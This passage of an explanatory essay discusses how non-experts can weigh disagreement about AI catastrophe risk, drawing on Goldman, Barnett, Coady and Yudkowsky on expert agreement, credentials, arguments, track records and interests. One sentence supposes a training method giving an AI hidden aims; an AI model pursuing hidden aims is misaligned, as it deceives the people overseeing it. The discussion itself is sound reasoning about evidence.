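But ignorance doesn't explain the doubts of the sceptics in the 2023 project, who studied the case for worry at length and hardly changed their minds. They could also argue that predictions of the end of the world have always been wrong so far, so a person who discounts such predictions will nearly always be right.

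That last point is a good reason to start out sceptical, but it can't settle the matter, because anyone who used it to dismiss every such prediction would also dismiss a true one. The debunking argument therefore seriously undermines the lack of concern among researchers who had never looked into the question, but it counts much less against the views of sceptics who had studied it.

Someone who accepts both debunking arguments, and so discounts what people on both sides say, should base their estimate of the chance of catastrophe on the rest of the evidence rather than settle on 50%. That evidence could support a high probability or a very low one.

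### Counting experts who are not independent

Most people can't judge the technical arguments, so they have to decide whom to trust. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that can help a layperson choose between experts who disagree: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

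Counting how many experts agree is the easiest method, but it can be badly misleading. Goldman gives the example of a guru with slavish followers. If they believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's own opinion. The philosopher Zach Barnett proposes asking more generally whether we could have expected the agreement in advance. If we could have predicted with certainty that twenty people would reach the same conclusion, their shared belief is no stronger as evidence than one of them believing it alone. A long list of names on a warning about AI is therefore weaker evidence if many of those people could have been expected to sign. The same applies to the agreement of a department's professors who have all considered the subject fringe since graduate school.

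But dependence doesn't always make agreement worthless. *When experts disagree* (2006), by the philosopher David Coady, argues that Goldman's principle does not always hold. For example, junior researchers may defer to a senior scientist because they have watched her correctly predict the behaviour of five models, and would stop if her predictions began to fail. Their trust is some evidence that she is reliable. Most real groups fall between these researchers and the guru's followers.

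Credentials have a similar problem. Goldman points out that established experts certify newcomers who have mastered their methods and accept what they regard as the basic facts. A machine-learning doctorate or an AI safety fellowship shows competence, but it also partly reflects agreement with the people who awarded it.

Arguments can help even a layperson who can't check every premise. A reader may be unable to tell whether a training method would give an AI hidden aims, but can notice if one side keeps answering objections while the other just repeats itself. Goldman calls this an inconclusive indicator of greater expertise, and warns that quick and polished answers may only show skill at debating. Yudkowsky's post *Argument Screens Off Authority* uses the example of a pavement that is slippery because a sprinkler runs at night. Once you know the sprinkler is on, knowing that it is night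 doesn't help you predict whether the pavement is slippery. In the same way, the more of an argument you can check, the less it matters who made it. Few outsiders can check all of the argument about AI, so the speaker's expertise still matters for the parts they can't.

Track records are most useful for claims similar to the ones already tested. Someone who has forecast model abilities well for three years deserves some trust in their forecast for the fourth. That record helps little in deciding whose p(doom) to believe, as the forecasting tournament showed.

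Both sides have interests, so pointing out one side's interests can't settle the dispute. A reader can learn more from people whose views are unexpected given their jobs and friends, such as a chip executive who wants a slowdown or a safety researcher who concludes that a particular danger is smaller than she thought. Such people also make good news stories, so it helps to know how many of their colleagues saw the same evidence and did not change their minds.
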